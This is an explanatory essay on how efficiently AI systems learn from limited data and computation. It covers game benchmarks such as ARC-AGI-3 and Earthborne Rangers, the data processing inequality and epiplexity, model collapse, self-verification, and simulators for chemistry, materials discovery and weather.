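In video games, researchers can count hours of practice directly. One standard test gives a program about two hours of play at each of 26 old Atari games and compares its scores with those of a human tester who had practised for about as long. In 2021, EfficientZero became the first program to beat the tester on average. It learned by practising inside its own model of each game and by repeatedly reviewing its earlier play.

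EfficientZero V2 averaged 2.43 in 2024 on a scale where random play scores 0 and the tester scores 1, according to the LessWrong essay. Enormous wins in some fast action games raised that average, and the program beat the tester at only 15 of the 26 games. In Private Eye, where rewards are rare and take long exploration to find, it scored 100 points against the tester's roughly 70,000. A person who sees a locked door guesses that there is a key somewhere, but the program had to discover this by accident.

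Later programs have needed no live practice. In 2025, Dreamer 4 learned to simulate the building game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded human play. It practised only inside that simulation and could then find diamonds in the real game, a task that takes thousands of steps. It did much better than earlier programs that had learned from 100 times as much recorded play.

Byrnes objects to counting only real play when comparing machines with people. AlphaZero played tens of millions of games, and he says this would be important even if all but a hundred had taken place "in its head". People clearly don't imagine millions of games. He is right if the question is whether machines learn the way people do. But he also says such methods are useful to anyone with plenty of computing power and strictly limited data, which is the situation of an AI studying a rare disease.

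### Counting actions in ARC-AGI-3

Language models can try to learn a new game as they play it, without retraining. ARC-AGI-3, which the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, measures how quickly they do so. Its puzzle games are played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. The player sees which controls are available but gets no instructions, and has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels of increasing difficulty.

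ARC Prize counts an action each time the player submits a move that affects the game, while thinking and outside calculation are free. For each level, the human standard is the median number of actions among first-time players who completed it. The AI's score is

(human actions ÷ AI actions)²,

so an AI that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Being faster than people can raise the score for a level to 115% at most, which makes up for a slightly slow level elsewhere. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the fifth has five times the weight of the first, and an AI that never completes it can't score more than 67%.

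The human standard leaves out everyone who failed the level, so it is higher than it may sound. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests of 458 members of the public. On the 25 games that anyone can now download, they finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). When ARC Prize says that people can solve all the games, it means that at least two people solved each one.

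ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 Astra scored 62.7% on the benchmark's games with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and controls what it remembers. With the first, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. With the second, it also kept its private reasoning from one move to the next and summarised the record when it got too long. Using the second harness and Astra's highest reasoning setting, it took fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

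Memory had made a similar difference to an older model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% once it could keep its reasoning. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%. The company had an interest in the higher score, but letting the model keep its reasoning is reasonable, because a person who forgot every thought after each move would also play badly.

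Models also learn faster if they write the rules as a computer program. In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write their theory of each game as code, check it against every move so far, use it to plan, and stop following the plan as soon as a prediction failed. With this system, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 improved from 58.7% to 99.2% on the public games. On the ten hardest games, an older model scored 72.9% with the whole system, 58.8% when it wrote its theory in prose instead of code, and 52.4% when it continued with a plan after a prediction had failed.

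This resembles the way scientists are supposed to work, but the games make it much easier. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, so one failed prediction proves that the theory is wrong. In a cell culture experiment, a prediction can also fail because of a mistake, such as leaving the incubator open. ARC Prize itself warns that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

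### Thirty plays of a board game

Two months before Astra's result, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) had seemed to show the opposite. Its test, EBR-bench, uses Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based game. Players can achieve up to 21 objectives, and an experienced person takes two to four hours to play once. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played up to 30 times. They had the rulebook, could take notes, and were told that only the last fifth of their plays would count. None improved, and all stayed far below an expert's 20 objectives.

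The models kept making the same basic mistake of losing too many cards to fatigue. In this game, fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round and gets about 15 rounds a day, while someone playing at random loses 3.5 cards a round. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1, so they got only about half as many rounds as the expert. They also kept choosing similar decks when they could have used their practice plays to try others.

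Epoch then gave the models a strategy guide containing all the advice one experienced player could think of. They achieved only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, which Epoch considered modest for what was almost an answer key. Epoch later noted that a better guide, with more specific step-by-step instructions, had a larger effect. The models could evidently follow good advice, but they couldn't work it out from their own games.

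These results are already out of date. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, which Epoch keeps updating, reports that the best models now do better on average than the median human player and occasionally match the top ones. The human figures come from 13 people who learned the game under similar conditions in summer 2026.

Astra made the biggest jump, by finding that one card could be used to avoid much of the fatigue and travel that make the game hard. The best human player had found the same trick. Other models had played the card but had not made full use of it. Epoch has since banned the card, because it wants to measure all-round learning rather than whether a model can discover "one weird trick". The ban makes sense for a benchmark, but the trick may be the more interesting result for science, where one surprising discovery can make the rest of a problem easy.

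Epoch separates learning from initial skill by comparing how a model does with ten plays and with only two. In July the extra practice made no difference or lowered the score. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was achieving five more objectives with the extra practice in one version of the test, and other leading models two or three more. Epoch also tried 18 plays but gave up because the additional ones had little effect, so the models may be learning the easy lessons and then getting stuck. An outside audit found that models filled their notes with anecdotes and left contradictions uncorrected. The auditors thought a different setup might bring out more learning, and Epoch considers this likely.

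### Hidden rules in DiG-bench

*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) has 70 games that use short strings of letters and symbols instead of pictures. The player has to discover both the rules and the goal. In one game, for example, the player must discover that lilies grow only on the graves of roses. Many games include a practice mode where the player can experiment.

Claude Opus 5, the best model tested on all 70 games, won 50. For each game, at least one person won at the first attempt, but these were mostly people who enjoy puzzles, and an average person might well have won fewer games than Opus 5.

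Gemini 3.1 Pro won only 18 games, but it won 69 when Battleday and colleagues gave it a short description of the rules. Nearly all of its difficulty was therefore in working out the rules. On the levels that both Gemini and people completed, Gemini took 46 steps on average and people took 49. Those were probably the easier levels, but ARC Prize noticed the same pattern with other models, which tend either to miss the idea completely or to understand it and play about as efficiently as people.

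AI has since become much better at the public DiG-bench games. Zeng and colleagues report that Astra won 19 of the 21 on its highest setting, and all 21 when it wrote its theories as programs. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had guessed in issue 469 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, that AI would match people on DiG-bench by mid-2027. The 49 private games would be a better test, because developers can't have trained on them.

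### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because researchers tested different models. GPT-5.5, which learned nothing from 30 plays of Earthborne Rangers, also scored only 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3 with the original harness. Astra does much better on both.

The tests also measure different skills. In ARC-AGI-3 and DiG-bench, the hard part is discovering the rules, and a player who has done that can usually plan the rest. In Earthborne Rangers, the player gets the rulebook at the start and has to learn how to play well. A bad result may come from a poor deck, a reckless move three hours earlier or an unlucky draw, and the game doesn't show the player which. A model can represent a small world with exact rules in a program of a few hundred lines, but good judgement about a long and varied game is harder to write down.

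The length of a game alone doesn't seem to be the problem. Zeng and colleagues also tried Astra on MazeBench, which involves tens of thousands of moves, and with its theories written as programs it matched the median of the top 50 human players. Skill at one kind of game also doesn't always carry over to another. An agent built on Opus 5 had scored 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, but it did no better than Opus 5 alone on the hardest DiG-bench games.

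To find out which features matter, researchers could take unpublished games like those in DiG-bench and change one feature at a time. In one version, each rule might work only some of the time, and in another, a choice might have no visible effect until a hundred moves later. The same model, with the same memory, would play every version, and so would a group of people.

The comparison with people is essential because noise slows down every learner. Suppose one move works 50% of the time and another 60%. Even a perfect statistician would have to try each about 390 times for a four-in-five chance of finding a significant difference at the usual 5% level. If one always worked and the other never did, a single try of each would be enough. A model that needed hundreds of tries in the noisy game might therefore be learning as well as anyone could. Machines might do better than people, who often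 see patterns in chance results. If AI kept its lead as the games became noisier and the delays longer, it would be hard to argue that it learns poorly from few examples within a session. If it fell behind, Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score would be much weaker evidence about how AI would do in science.

### The kind of learning that research needs

A model evaluating a new trial of 300 patients would mainly use in-context learning. The results fit easily into one session, and the model can interpret them using what it learned about the disease in training. How much text the training required doesn't matter at that point, as long as it taught the model the right concepts.

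Inefficient training matters when the literature doesn't contain the concepts a model needs to learn. If only six laboratories in the world can grow a certain kind of cell, and most of what they know has never appeared in a paper, no developer can buy enough examples to train a model in the usual way, but a student could learn the technique in a summer at one of those laboratories.

Much of research ability falls between these cases. A chemist who has worked on catalysts for ten years may have finished only a few dozen projects, yet she has some feel for which new ones will fail. An AI could keep such experience in its notes, as the models do in Earthborne Rangers, or developers could train it into the weights. But a few dozen examples are very few for current training methods, and the notes have only recently begun to help. People probably still have their clearest advantage here, although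 it may be shrinking, since the models were getting nothing from their notes as recently as July.

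## Whether computation can replace observation

An AI that learns too little from 300 patients with a disease may not be able to get more patients, but it can do more computing. It can reread the results, simulate patients or set itself thousands of practice problems. A theorem from information theory seems to rule out learning anything new about the disease this way.

### The data processing inequality

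Information theorists measure information in bits. One bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. The mutual information I(W; X) is the average number of bits that X provides about W. Suppose a drug is as likely to work as not, and a small trial gives the right verdict 90% of the time. The verdict then provides roughly 0.53 bits about whether the drug works.

The data processing inequality covers any case in which a source W produces data X and someone computes Y from X alone. It states that

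I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; X).

Processing data can't add information about their source. The verdict of that trial provides at most 0.53 bits, however long anyone studies it. A second trial of the same quality would bring the total to about 0.74. X has to include everything else the analyst knows about the drug, such as earlier papers. A well-read AI may therefore start with more information about the drug than a doctor, but it can't add to that information by thinking.

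AlphaZero makes this puzzling because it became superhuman starting from rules that fit on a page. A related theorem limits the information in a computation's output to little more than its inputs and program contain. By that measure, AlphaZero's trained network holds little more information than the rules and a short learning algorithm, although what it learned takes up megabytes.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) that the theorems are correct but assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer would know the best move in every chess position as soon as it learned the rules, so it would learn nothing from AlphaZero's games. People and real computers can't work out everything that follows from what they know, so they can learn a great deal from a computation even if its result was already implied.

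### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues therefore define information relative to an observer with a limited computing budget, T. Consider all the programs that can predict some data X within that budget. Describing the data with the help of a program P takes, on average,

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

bits. The first term is the length of the program, and the second is the surprise that remains, meaning the extra bits needed to correct its predictions. Let P* be the program with the smallest total. Its length is the epiplexity of the data, and the remaining surprise is their time-bounded entropy:

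S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)].

Epiplexity is the amount of structure that this observer can learn from the data, and time-bounded entropy is the part that still looks random to it. A million coin tosses have almost no epiplexity, because no program can predict them better than chance, but they have a million bits of time-bounded entropy. A million alternating zeros and ones have hardly any of either. Computers produce "random" numbers by applying a fixed formula to a short seed. An unlimited observer would find no more information in those numbers than in the seed, but to any realistic program, the output of a good formula looks like coin tosses. Computation can therefore create information for a limited observer, though in this case the information is only noise.

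Nobody can search through every possible program, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their simpler method records the network's loss on each batch before training on it. The estimate is the area between the loss curve and its final level. If the loss fell in a straight line from 5 bits per token to 3 over a billion tokens, the area would be a billion bits, or 125 megabytes of structure. The area is small for pure noise, because the loss never falls, and for a trivial pattern, because the loss falls almost at once.

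This shortcut isn't rigorous. The stricter method trains a student network on data generated by a teacher network and adds up how far their predictions differ at each step. It usually takes two to ten times as long and gives lower estimates, but the two methods' estimates correlate well.

In one experiment, Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. The researchers ran three such rules for 48 steps on random rows of 64 cells, then trained language models to predict the last row from the first. The models soon predicted rule 15 almost perfectly, because it produces a simple repeating pattern. They made no progress on rule 30, whose output was effectively random to them. On rule 54 they kept improving slowly, and only this rule produced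 much epiplexity, or learnable structure. All three rules are equally short and take the same computation to run, so the amount of learnable structure depends on the rule.

Finzi and colleagues warn that epiplexity measures how much structure a model can learn from data, not whether that structure will help with a particular task. They trained one model on chess games written in the usual order, with the final position last, and another on games with the final position first. The second model had to work out how each game had reached its ending, and its data had higher epiplexity. It was later much better than the first at judging which side was ahead in a position, but only about as good at solving chess puzzles. Likewise, learning everything about rule 54 might not teach a model anything about the liver.

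### Three kinds of fact

Finzi and colleagues' argument supports dividing scientific facts into three kinds by how far computation can establish them, though they don't make this division themselves.

Some facts follow from known rules that a computer can run quickly. In Go, for example, nobody can calculate perfect play on a full-sized board, but a computer can play enough games to find better moves than any person's. Theorem proving is mostly similar, since the axioms are known and a computer can check each step quickly. But finding a proof may take a very long search, and the standard axioms leave a few famous questions undecided.

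Other facts follow from known rules that take too much computation to apply. Physicists know the quantum equations for the electrons in a metal, but storing the exact state of 300 interacting electron spins would generally take 2^300 numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Finzi and colleagues mention superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance in some cold materials, as behaviour that isn't apparent from the microscopic laws. Physicists had those laws for about thirty years before they explained ordinary superconductors in 1957, and they still don't agree on how the copper-oxide superconductors discovered in 1986 work. Better approximations or faster computers could settle such questions without a new measurement.

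Protein folding is like superconductivity in that physics determines the outcome, but simulating the whole process usually takes too much computation. AlphaFold instead learned to predict proteins' shapes from measured ones. Observation could replace computation here because real proteins fold according to the laws of physics whether or not anyone can do the calculation, so measuring a protein gives its shape directly.

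Finally, some facts depend on unknown rules or unmeasured conditions. A patient's response to a drug depends on both. Biologists don't know everything the drug does in the body, and doctors don't know everything about the patient's genes and gut bacteria, or whether they skip tablets. Even a perfect simulator of human biology would need measurements of the particular patient. If two patients have identical records but respond differently, no analysis of the records can show which of them will recover, though a blood test might.

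Most research depends both on facts that can be calculated from known theory and on facts that have to be measured. How tightly a drug binds to a protein follows from known physics, but its side effects depend heavily on things nobody has measured. The superconducting temperature of a perfect crystal can be calculated with a lot of computing power, but a real sample also contains impurities, which have to be measured. An AI with plenty of computing power and no laboratory could therefore become superhuman at choosing molecules and still be poor at predicting which patients they will help.

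*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, September 2026) tests how much a model can learn without any observations. Two networks started from random weights. One wrote small computer programs, and the other learned to predict their output. The first earned rewards for programs that built on what the second had recently learned. The researchers then tested the second network on real text, images, speech, melodies and DNA, without training it on any of them. Its predictions improved steadily with more self-play, although the researchers had used samples of text and DNA to choose the training settings.

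Cowsik and colleagues think that the network learned general patterns, such as copying and recursion, which occur in many kinds of data. They contrast these with "contingent information", the particular facts and symbols in a dataset. A network trained this way might detect a recurring phrase in a medical record, but it could not have learned from that training what penicillin does.

### Model collapse

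If a model generates data about the world and trains on them with no outside check, it can lose information it had at the start. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) calls this model collapse. The model first loses information about rare cases. Later, its output may vary much less and look little like the original data. The main cause is that any finite sample leaves some things out. Errors also arise when the network can't represent the data exactly or training doesn't find the best weights.

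Suppose one patient in a trial of 1,000 has a rare reaction. A model that matches the trial perfectly generates 1,000 imaginary patients, and the next model learns only from those. There is a 37% chance that none of them has the reaction, in which case no later model can recover it. After ten rounds of this, the chance that the reaction has disappeared is about 84%.

Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later model on text generated by the one before. The later models got worse at predicting the real articles. By the fifth generation, a model given a passage about medieval church towers wrote about something translated into more than 100 languages. When the researchers mixed in a random 10% of the original text in each round of training, the models got only slightly worse.

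Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that developers don't usually throw their old data away. They analysed what happens when a researcher fits a simple linear model repeatedly, each time generating a new batch of data from the latest fit. Let e be the average error of the first fit, which uses only real data. If each batch replaces the one before, the error after n fits is

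n × e.

If the researcher keeps all the data, including the real data, it is

(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × e,

which never exceeds about 1.64 × e. The later terms shrink because the nth batch makes up only 1/n of the data, so its noise moves the estimate by 1/n as much, and the error depends on the square of that. After ten fits, the error is 10e with replacement and 1.55e without.

The same contrast appeared in networks trained on children's stories and on the three-dimensional shapes of drug-like molecules. In the molecule experiment, eight rounds of replacement made the model worse, while keeping the old data left its error roughly constant. The language models trained with the old data kept in did as well as before or slightly better, but they were also trained for more steps.

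*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) objects that mixing in real data doesn't generally prevent the damage unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. But one of its main comparisons holds the total amount of data fixed, so each synthetic example replaces a real one, which does more harm than adding synthetic examples to all the real data. A laboratory that keeps its measurements can probably avoid the worst of model collapse. However, by Gerstgrasser and colleagues' formula, the error never falls below e, the error of the first fit to real data, so adding imaginary patients doesn't improve the model.

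AlphaZero's training didn't collapse, because the rules determined who won each game. An imperfect check can also help. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own output. The digits degenerated without a filter, but when an outside verifier rejected bad ones, they became about as sharp as those from a generator trained on 60,000 real images. They attribute the extra information to the verifier.

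They also proved, for linear models, that repeated filtering eventually brings the model's estimate to the verifier's, including any error in it. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points, but the verifier's estimate is 12. Filtering will improve a model that starts at 16 and worsen one that starts at 10.5, because it pulls both towards 12.

### Models that check their own answers

A model could also verify its own answers. This might work if it recognises a right answer more reliably than it produces one, a difference that *Mind the Gap* (2024) calls the generation-verification gap. Selecting answers this way doesn't violate the data processing inequality, because a mathematical answer follows from known rules and the model may already have all the information it needs to work it out.

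Jain tested this in *The Self-Verification Cliff* on 86 competition problems with whole-number answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini attempted each problem eight times. At least one attempt was right on 47 problems (54.7%), but when the model had to choose the best attempt, it chose a right one on only 36 (41.9%). Google's Gemini-3.5-flash also missed most of the possible gain from choosing among its attempts, and the stronger of the two models had the larger gap.

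A stronger model from another company made better choices by 3.5 percentage points, while a weaker one did worse by 2.3. There were so few problems that these differences amount to only three problems and two, and could easily be chance. The main gap is less likely to be chance, but both models are small members of their model families, and Jain tested only mathematics.

Imperfect selection can still be useful. Jain reports that GPT-5.4-mini recovered 36% of the possible gain, which implies that a single attempt was right about 35% of the time. The chosen answers were therefore better than average, and training on them might help. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) found that such training improved Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The model wrote eight answers to each question, filtered them with its own checks and trained on those that passed. Its scores rose by 10 and 6.7 points on two sets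 of competition problems.

However, the improvement may not last. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found that models trained on rewards from their own signals improved at first and then collapsed. Such training reinforces the answers a model already gives most often. If it gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, training may push the first towards 100%, which helps only if the first is right. A proof checker can catch a mistake in mathematics, but a model's confident mistake about a drug may go uncorrected until someone runs a trial.

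### When self-play adds something to learn

Self-play with language models usually involves a proposer that writes problems, a solver that attempts them and a verifier that marks the answers. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that such systems often improve for a few rounds and then stall. In one earlier system, the proposer drifted towards problems like f(x) = x, where the output is the same as the input. The solver gets these right every time and learns nothing from them. Problems that are far too hard don't help either, because they are effectively noise to the solver.

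Liu and colleagues ran self-play on programming puzzles and estimated the epiplexity of the problems after each round. The estimates fluctuated wildly instead of rising, and the solver eventually got worse. Their experiments were small, and they acknowledge that few researchers have tested epiplexity as a measure. Still, the result helps explain why generating more problems often isn't enough.

Liu and colleagues propose that the proposer and verifier should improve along with the solver, and that the model should grow or think for longer as the problems get richer. The system should also look for outside information that suits its current level, because a closed loop can't get beyond what it already contains. *Search Self-play* (2025) partly did this by giving the proposer a search engine. That works if somebody has already published the missing fact, but otherwise the system needs an experiment.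 Liu and colleagues also admit that their first proposal currently works only where answers are easy to check, and suggest that in healthcare, checking an answer may be harder than producing one.

### How to test for new knowledge

The data processing inequality implies that self-generated data can't reveal a fact that depends on conditions that leave no trace in the existing data. If an AI seems to discover such a fact, either it had another source, such as a verifier or a researcher who chose which outputs to keep, or the existing data implied the fact and no one had noticed. Scientists often can't tell how much their data imply without testing it.

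Researchers could give two copies of a model the same measurements. One copy would also train on data it generated itself, while the other would use the same amount of computation to train repeatedly on the measurements alone. Both would then predict the results of several hundred experiments that nobody had run, and the researchers would seal the predictions before a laboratory ran them. They could include some questions whose answers were decided by a coin toss, such as which of two identical-looking vials contains the drug. Neither copy should beat chance on those questions, and if one did, information about the answers must have leaked.

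If the copy also trained on self-generated data predicted the real experiments better, the extra training would have brought out something the measurements already implied. Success would be most impressive on questions that experts had thought depended on unknown biology. It would show that those questions needed less observation than the experts believed, though it wouldn't refute the theorem.

Chemists have used a prediction to correct a measurement without any AI. In 1871, Dmitri Mendeleev used the pattern in his periodic table to predict an undiscovered metal about six times as dense as water. Four years later, a French chemist found it, named it gallium and measured its density as 4.7 times that of water. Mendeleev, who had never seen the metal, suggested that the sample was impure, and a purer sample had a density of 5.9 times that of water. The density could be inferred from measurements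 of other elements. But Mendeleev also predicted several elements that don't exist, and chemists needed further observations to find out which predictions were wrong.

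## How well simulators stand in for experiments

Suppose researchers want to know a drug's average effect, in points on some scale. Patients vary, so a single patient's result typically misses the true average by 1 point, in a random direction. The researchers also have a simulator whose answer is always 0.1 points too high. Statisticians call the random variation noise and the constant error bias, and they usually compare the two by squaring them. The simulator's squared error is 0.01, however many times it is run. The average of n patients has an expected squared error of 1/n, so it is as accurate as the simulator at 100 patients and more accurate beyond that.

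Making the simulator a thousand times faster would not make its answer more accurate, but halving its bias would make it as good as 400 patients, up from 100. The number of patients it matches is 1 divided by the square of the bias.

Researchers can also combine the two sources. If they know roughly how large the simulator's errors tend to be, but not their direction, the best weighted average of the simulator's answer and n patients has an expected squared error of

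1/(100 + n).

The simulator then acts like 100 extra patients. In a trial of 20 people with a rare disease, it would cut the squared error from 0.05 to about 0.008, but in a trial of 10,000 it would hardly matter. Simulators are therefore potentially most useful where data are scarce. But researchers have to find out how large the bias is. They would need about 785 patients to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a bias of 0.1 against this much noise, at the usual 5% level. For a rare disease, they may have to trust a simulator checked only on other diseases.

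If a simulator overrates every drug by the same amount, it still ranks them correctly. Errors that vary from drug to drug are dangerous, because a search for the best candidate will favor the drugs the simulator overrates most. An AI trained in a simulator also learns the simulator's mistakes. For example, a robot trained on a simulated floor with too much grip will slip on real tiles. Engineers call the drop in performance from simulation to reality the sim-to-real gap.

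How closely a simulator matches experiments depends heavily on how well people know the rules of the system it simulates. Physicists have the equations for electrons in a molecule, but nobody has equations for a whole living cell.

### Learned models of atoms

Chemists can predict whether a molecule holds together, reacts or binds to a protein by solving quantum equations, but solving them exactly usually takes too much computation. They mostly use density functional theory (DFT), which works with the density of the electron cloud instead of tracking every electron. DFT's computing time grows with roughly the cube of the number of electrons, so a molecule twice as large takes about eight times as long.

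A learned interatomic potential is a neural network that approximates these calculations using a small fraction of the computation. It takes the elements and positions of the atoms and returns their energy and the force on each one. A program can then move the atoms a tiny distance, compute the new forces and repeat to simulate how the material behaves over time.

The network has to be trained on simulated examples. *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of more than 140 million density functional theory (DFT) calculations, covering 83 elements and arrangements of up to 350 atoms. The calculations took 6.6 billion core-hours, or about 750,000 years on a single processor core. Meta, which led the work, ran nearly all of them on servers that would otherwise have been idle.

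Levine and colleagues then compared several networks with DFT on tasks that chemists care about. Chemists usually want errors below about 1 kilocalorie per mole, because at room temperature an error of that size changes a predicted reaction rate about fivefold. The table gives the average errors of UMA-M-1.1, one of the best networks they tested.

| Task | Average difference from DFT (kcal/mol) |
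|---|---|
| Comparing the shapes that one flexible molecule can take | 0.06 |
| Adding or removing a proton | 0.55 |
| Energy between a drug-like molecule and a protein pocket | 1.77 |
| Adding or removing an electron | 3.15 |
| Energy between molecules pulled far apart | 3.18 |
| Changing how the electrons' spins line up, as in many metal compounds | 7.73 |

More training data helped with some problems more than others. When one network's training set grew 35-fold, its error on electron spins fell only from 9.9 to 7.0. Better designs may matter more than more data for the remaining problems. A later UMA network, UMA-S-1.2, reduced the error for distant molecules to 0.74.

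*UMA* (2025) describes networks trained on molecules from OMol25 alongside other kinds of material, so that one network could handle many branches of chemistry. *Pressure-transferable universal machine-learning potentials* (2026) reports that such networks can now replace DFT outright for a growing set of tasks. But most of their training examples are close to equilibrium, where the atoms are nearly at rest in a stable arrangement, and far fewer cover extreme pressure.

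A perfect imitation of density functional theory (DFT) would still have DFT's errors. The theory would be exact if chemists knew one term in the energy, the exchange-correlation functional, but they don't, so they have to choose among hundreds of approximations. Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, used slower, more accurate methods to calculate about 400,000 energy differences, and trained a network called Skala to supply the missing term. On a standard set of tests, its weighted average error was 2.8 kcal/mol, lower than that of leading approximations that take more computation. The researchers reduced the simulator's bias mainly by computing more, as one would expect where the rules are known but applying them takes too much computation.

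*UniFFBench* (Mannan, Bihani and colleagues, 2025) tested how well learned potentials match real materials, using about 1,500 minerals whose properties people had measured. Two of the first six networks failed on more than 85% of the minerals, often because the simulated crystal fell apart. Two newer networks trained on far more data completed every simulation, but their predicted densities were off by 5.3% and 6.9%, while practical work needs errors within 2–3%.

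DFT accounts for only part of the learned potentials' errors. On ten minerals that Mannan and colleagues examined closely, the learned potentials had an average density error of 5.2%, against 2.5% for DFT. The gap was much larger for stiffness. For calcite's resistance to shearing, the learned potentials had an error of 189%, against 2% for DFT. A network can get the forces on atoms nearly right and still misjudge how quickly those forces change as the crystal deforms, which determines stiffness. The tests covered only minerals, so the errors for alloys and glasses might be larger or smaller.

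Learned interatomic potentials have replaced many quantum-mechanical calculations, and they can reduce the number of experiments by ruling out bad candidates. Training them required a vast amount of data, but researchers could generate it with computers.

### GNoME and the A-Lab

The largest search of this kind is GNoME, which looked for stable crystals. Amil Merchant and colleagues at DeepMind presented it in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* in 2023. A crystal counts as stable if no mixture of other materials with the same elements in the same overall proportions has lower energy. Researchers had catalogued about 20,000 stable crystals through decades of experiments, and calculations had raised the number to 48,000.

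GNoME's network proposed new crystals, and DeepMind used DFT to calculate the energy of the promising ones, then trained the network on the results before the next round. The share of proposals that DFT confirmed rose from under 6% to over 80%. The search produced 2.2 million structures, of which about 380,000 remained stable when compared with one another. Melissa Du's *The Scientist and the Simulator* repeats an estimate that this would have taken about 800 years of traditional discovery, but the estimate compares calculated structures with materials that people have made and measured. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites a critique by the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, who found little evidence that GNoME's candidates were all three of new, credible and useful. However, other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures by the time DeepMind published.

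In the same issue of *Nature*, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that a Berkeley group's robotic laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 new compounds in 58 attempts over 17 days. The group chose its targets from a database of DFT calculations and cross-checked them against a similar database from DeepMind. The laboratory identified each product by X-ray diffraction, in which the pattern of scattered X-rays reveals how the atoms are arranged, and software interpreted the patterns.

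Josh Leeman and colleagues re-examined those patterns and concluded that none of the compounds was new. They thought about two-thirds were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds. In a disordered crystal, two similar elements share a set of places at random instead of each having its own. DFT calculations usually assume an ordered crystal at absolute zero, but a furnace is hot, and heat favors disorder.

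The A-Lab's developers have since accepted part of the criticism. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues say "new" meant new to their prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the software's training data by mistake. After reviewing the other 40 patterns by hand, they stood by 36 and called four inconclusive. They still count partly disordered versions of a target as successes, so part of the disagreement is over what counts as a success. *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* describes a program that compares crystals by shape and might have prevented some of the trouble. Within seconds, it found a close match in the existing database for every A-Lab crystal it examined, including two with the same composition.

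Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) reported a stricter test in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*. They took 34 compounds that three large databases listed as stable or nearly so, and tried to make each by melting the elements together in an electric arc. Only eight formed the predicted structure or a close relative with the same composition. Chemists had already reported three of those eight, and only three were new compounds by the strictest standard. Most of the failures were disordered or separated into several materials. In three of the cases classed as disordered, X-rays couldn't show whether the atoms were ordered, for instance because iron and cobalt scatter X-rays almost identically.

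Of the 31 compounds that appeared in more than one database, 14 were listed as stable in one and unstable in another. The researchers picked compounds that looked stable in at least one database, so they probably picked some that looked more stable than they were because of errors.

Two more predictions would have cut the group's attempts per success from about four to about one and a half. One model estimates from a compound's formula alone how likely it is to be disordered, and a learned potential can predict whether a structure's vibrations would make it fall apart. Of the 34 compounds the group tried to make, 11 looked stable in one of the databases and passed both checks. Eight of those formed, and none of the other 23 did. But Di Gianluca and colleagues noticed this pattern in the same 34 results, so someone has to test it on new compounds before we can rely on it.

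Success also varied widely between families of materials. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe an earlier team that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds in a family that chemists understand well, and another that made none of 15 in a less familiar one. Both teams used simulators based on the same kind of physics. Researchers therefore have the least reason to trust a simulator in unfamiliar families, where they most need a good one.

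### Weather

Forecasters also know most of the rules, since air obeys the laws of motion and heat. No computer can follow every gust and droplet, so forecasting programs divide the atmosphere into boxes several kilometres wide and approximate what happens inside them. According to Du, such programs extended reliable forecasts from one day to seven.

DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, learned to forecast weather from ERA5, an archive that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts built from decades of readings by satellites, balloons, ships and ground stations. Most places had no instruments at most times, so the Centre filled the gaps with a physical model. DeepMind trained GraphCast on 39 years of this record, or about 57,000 snapshots of the whole atmosphere six hours apart, each containing more than 200 million numbers.

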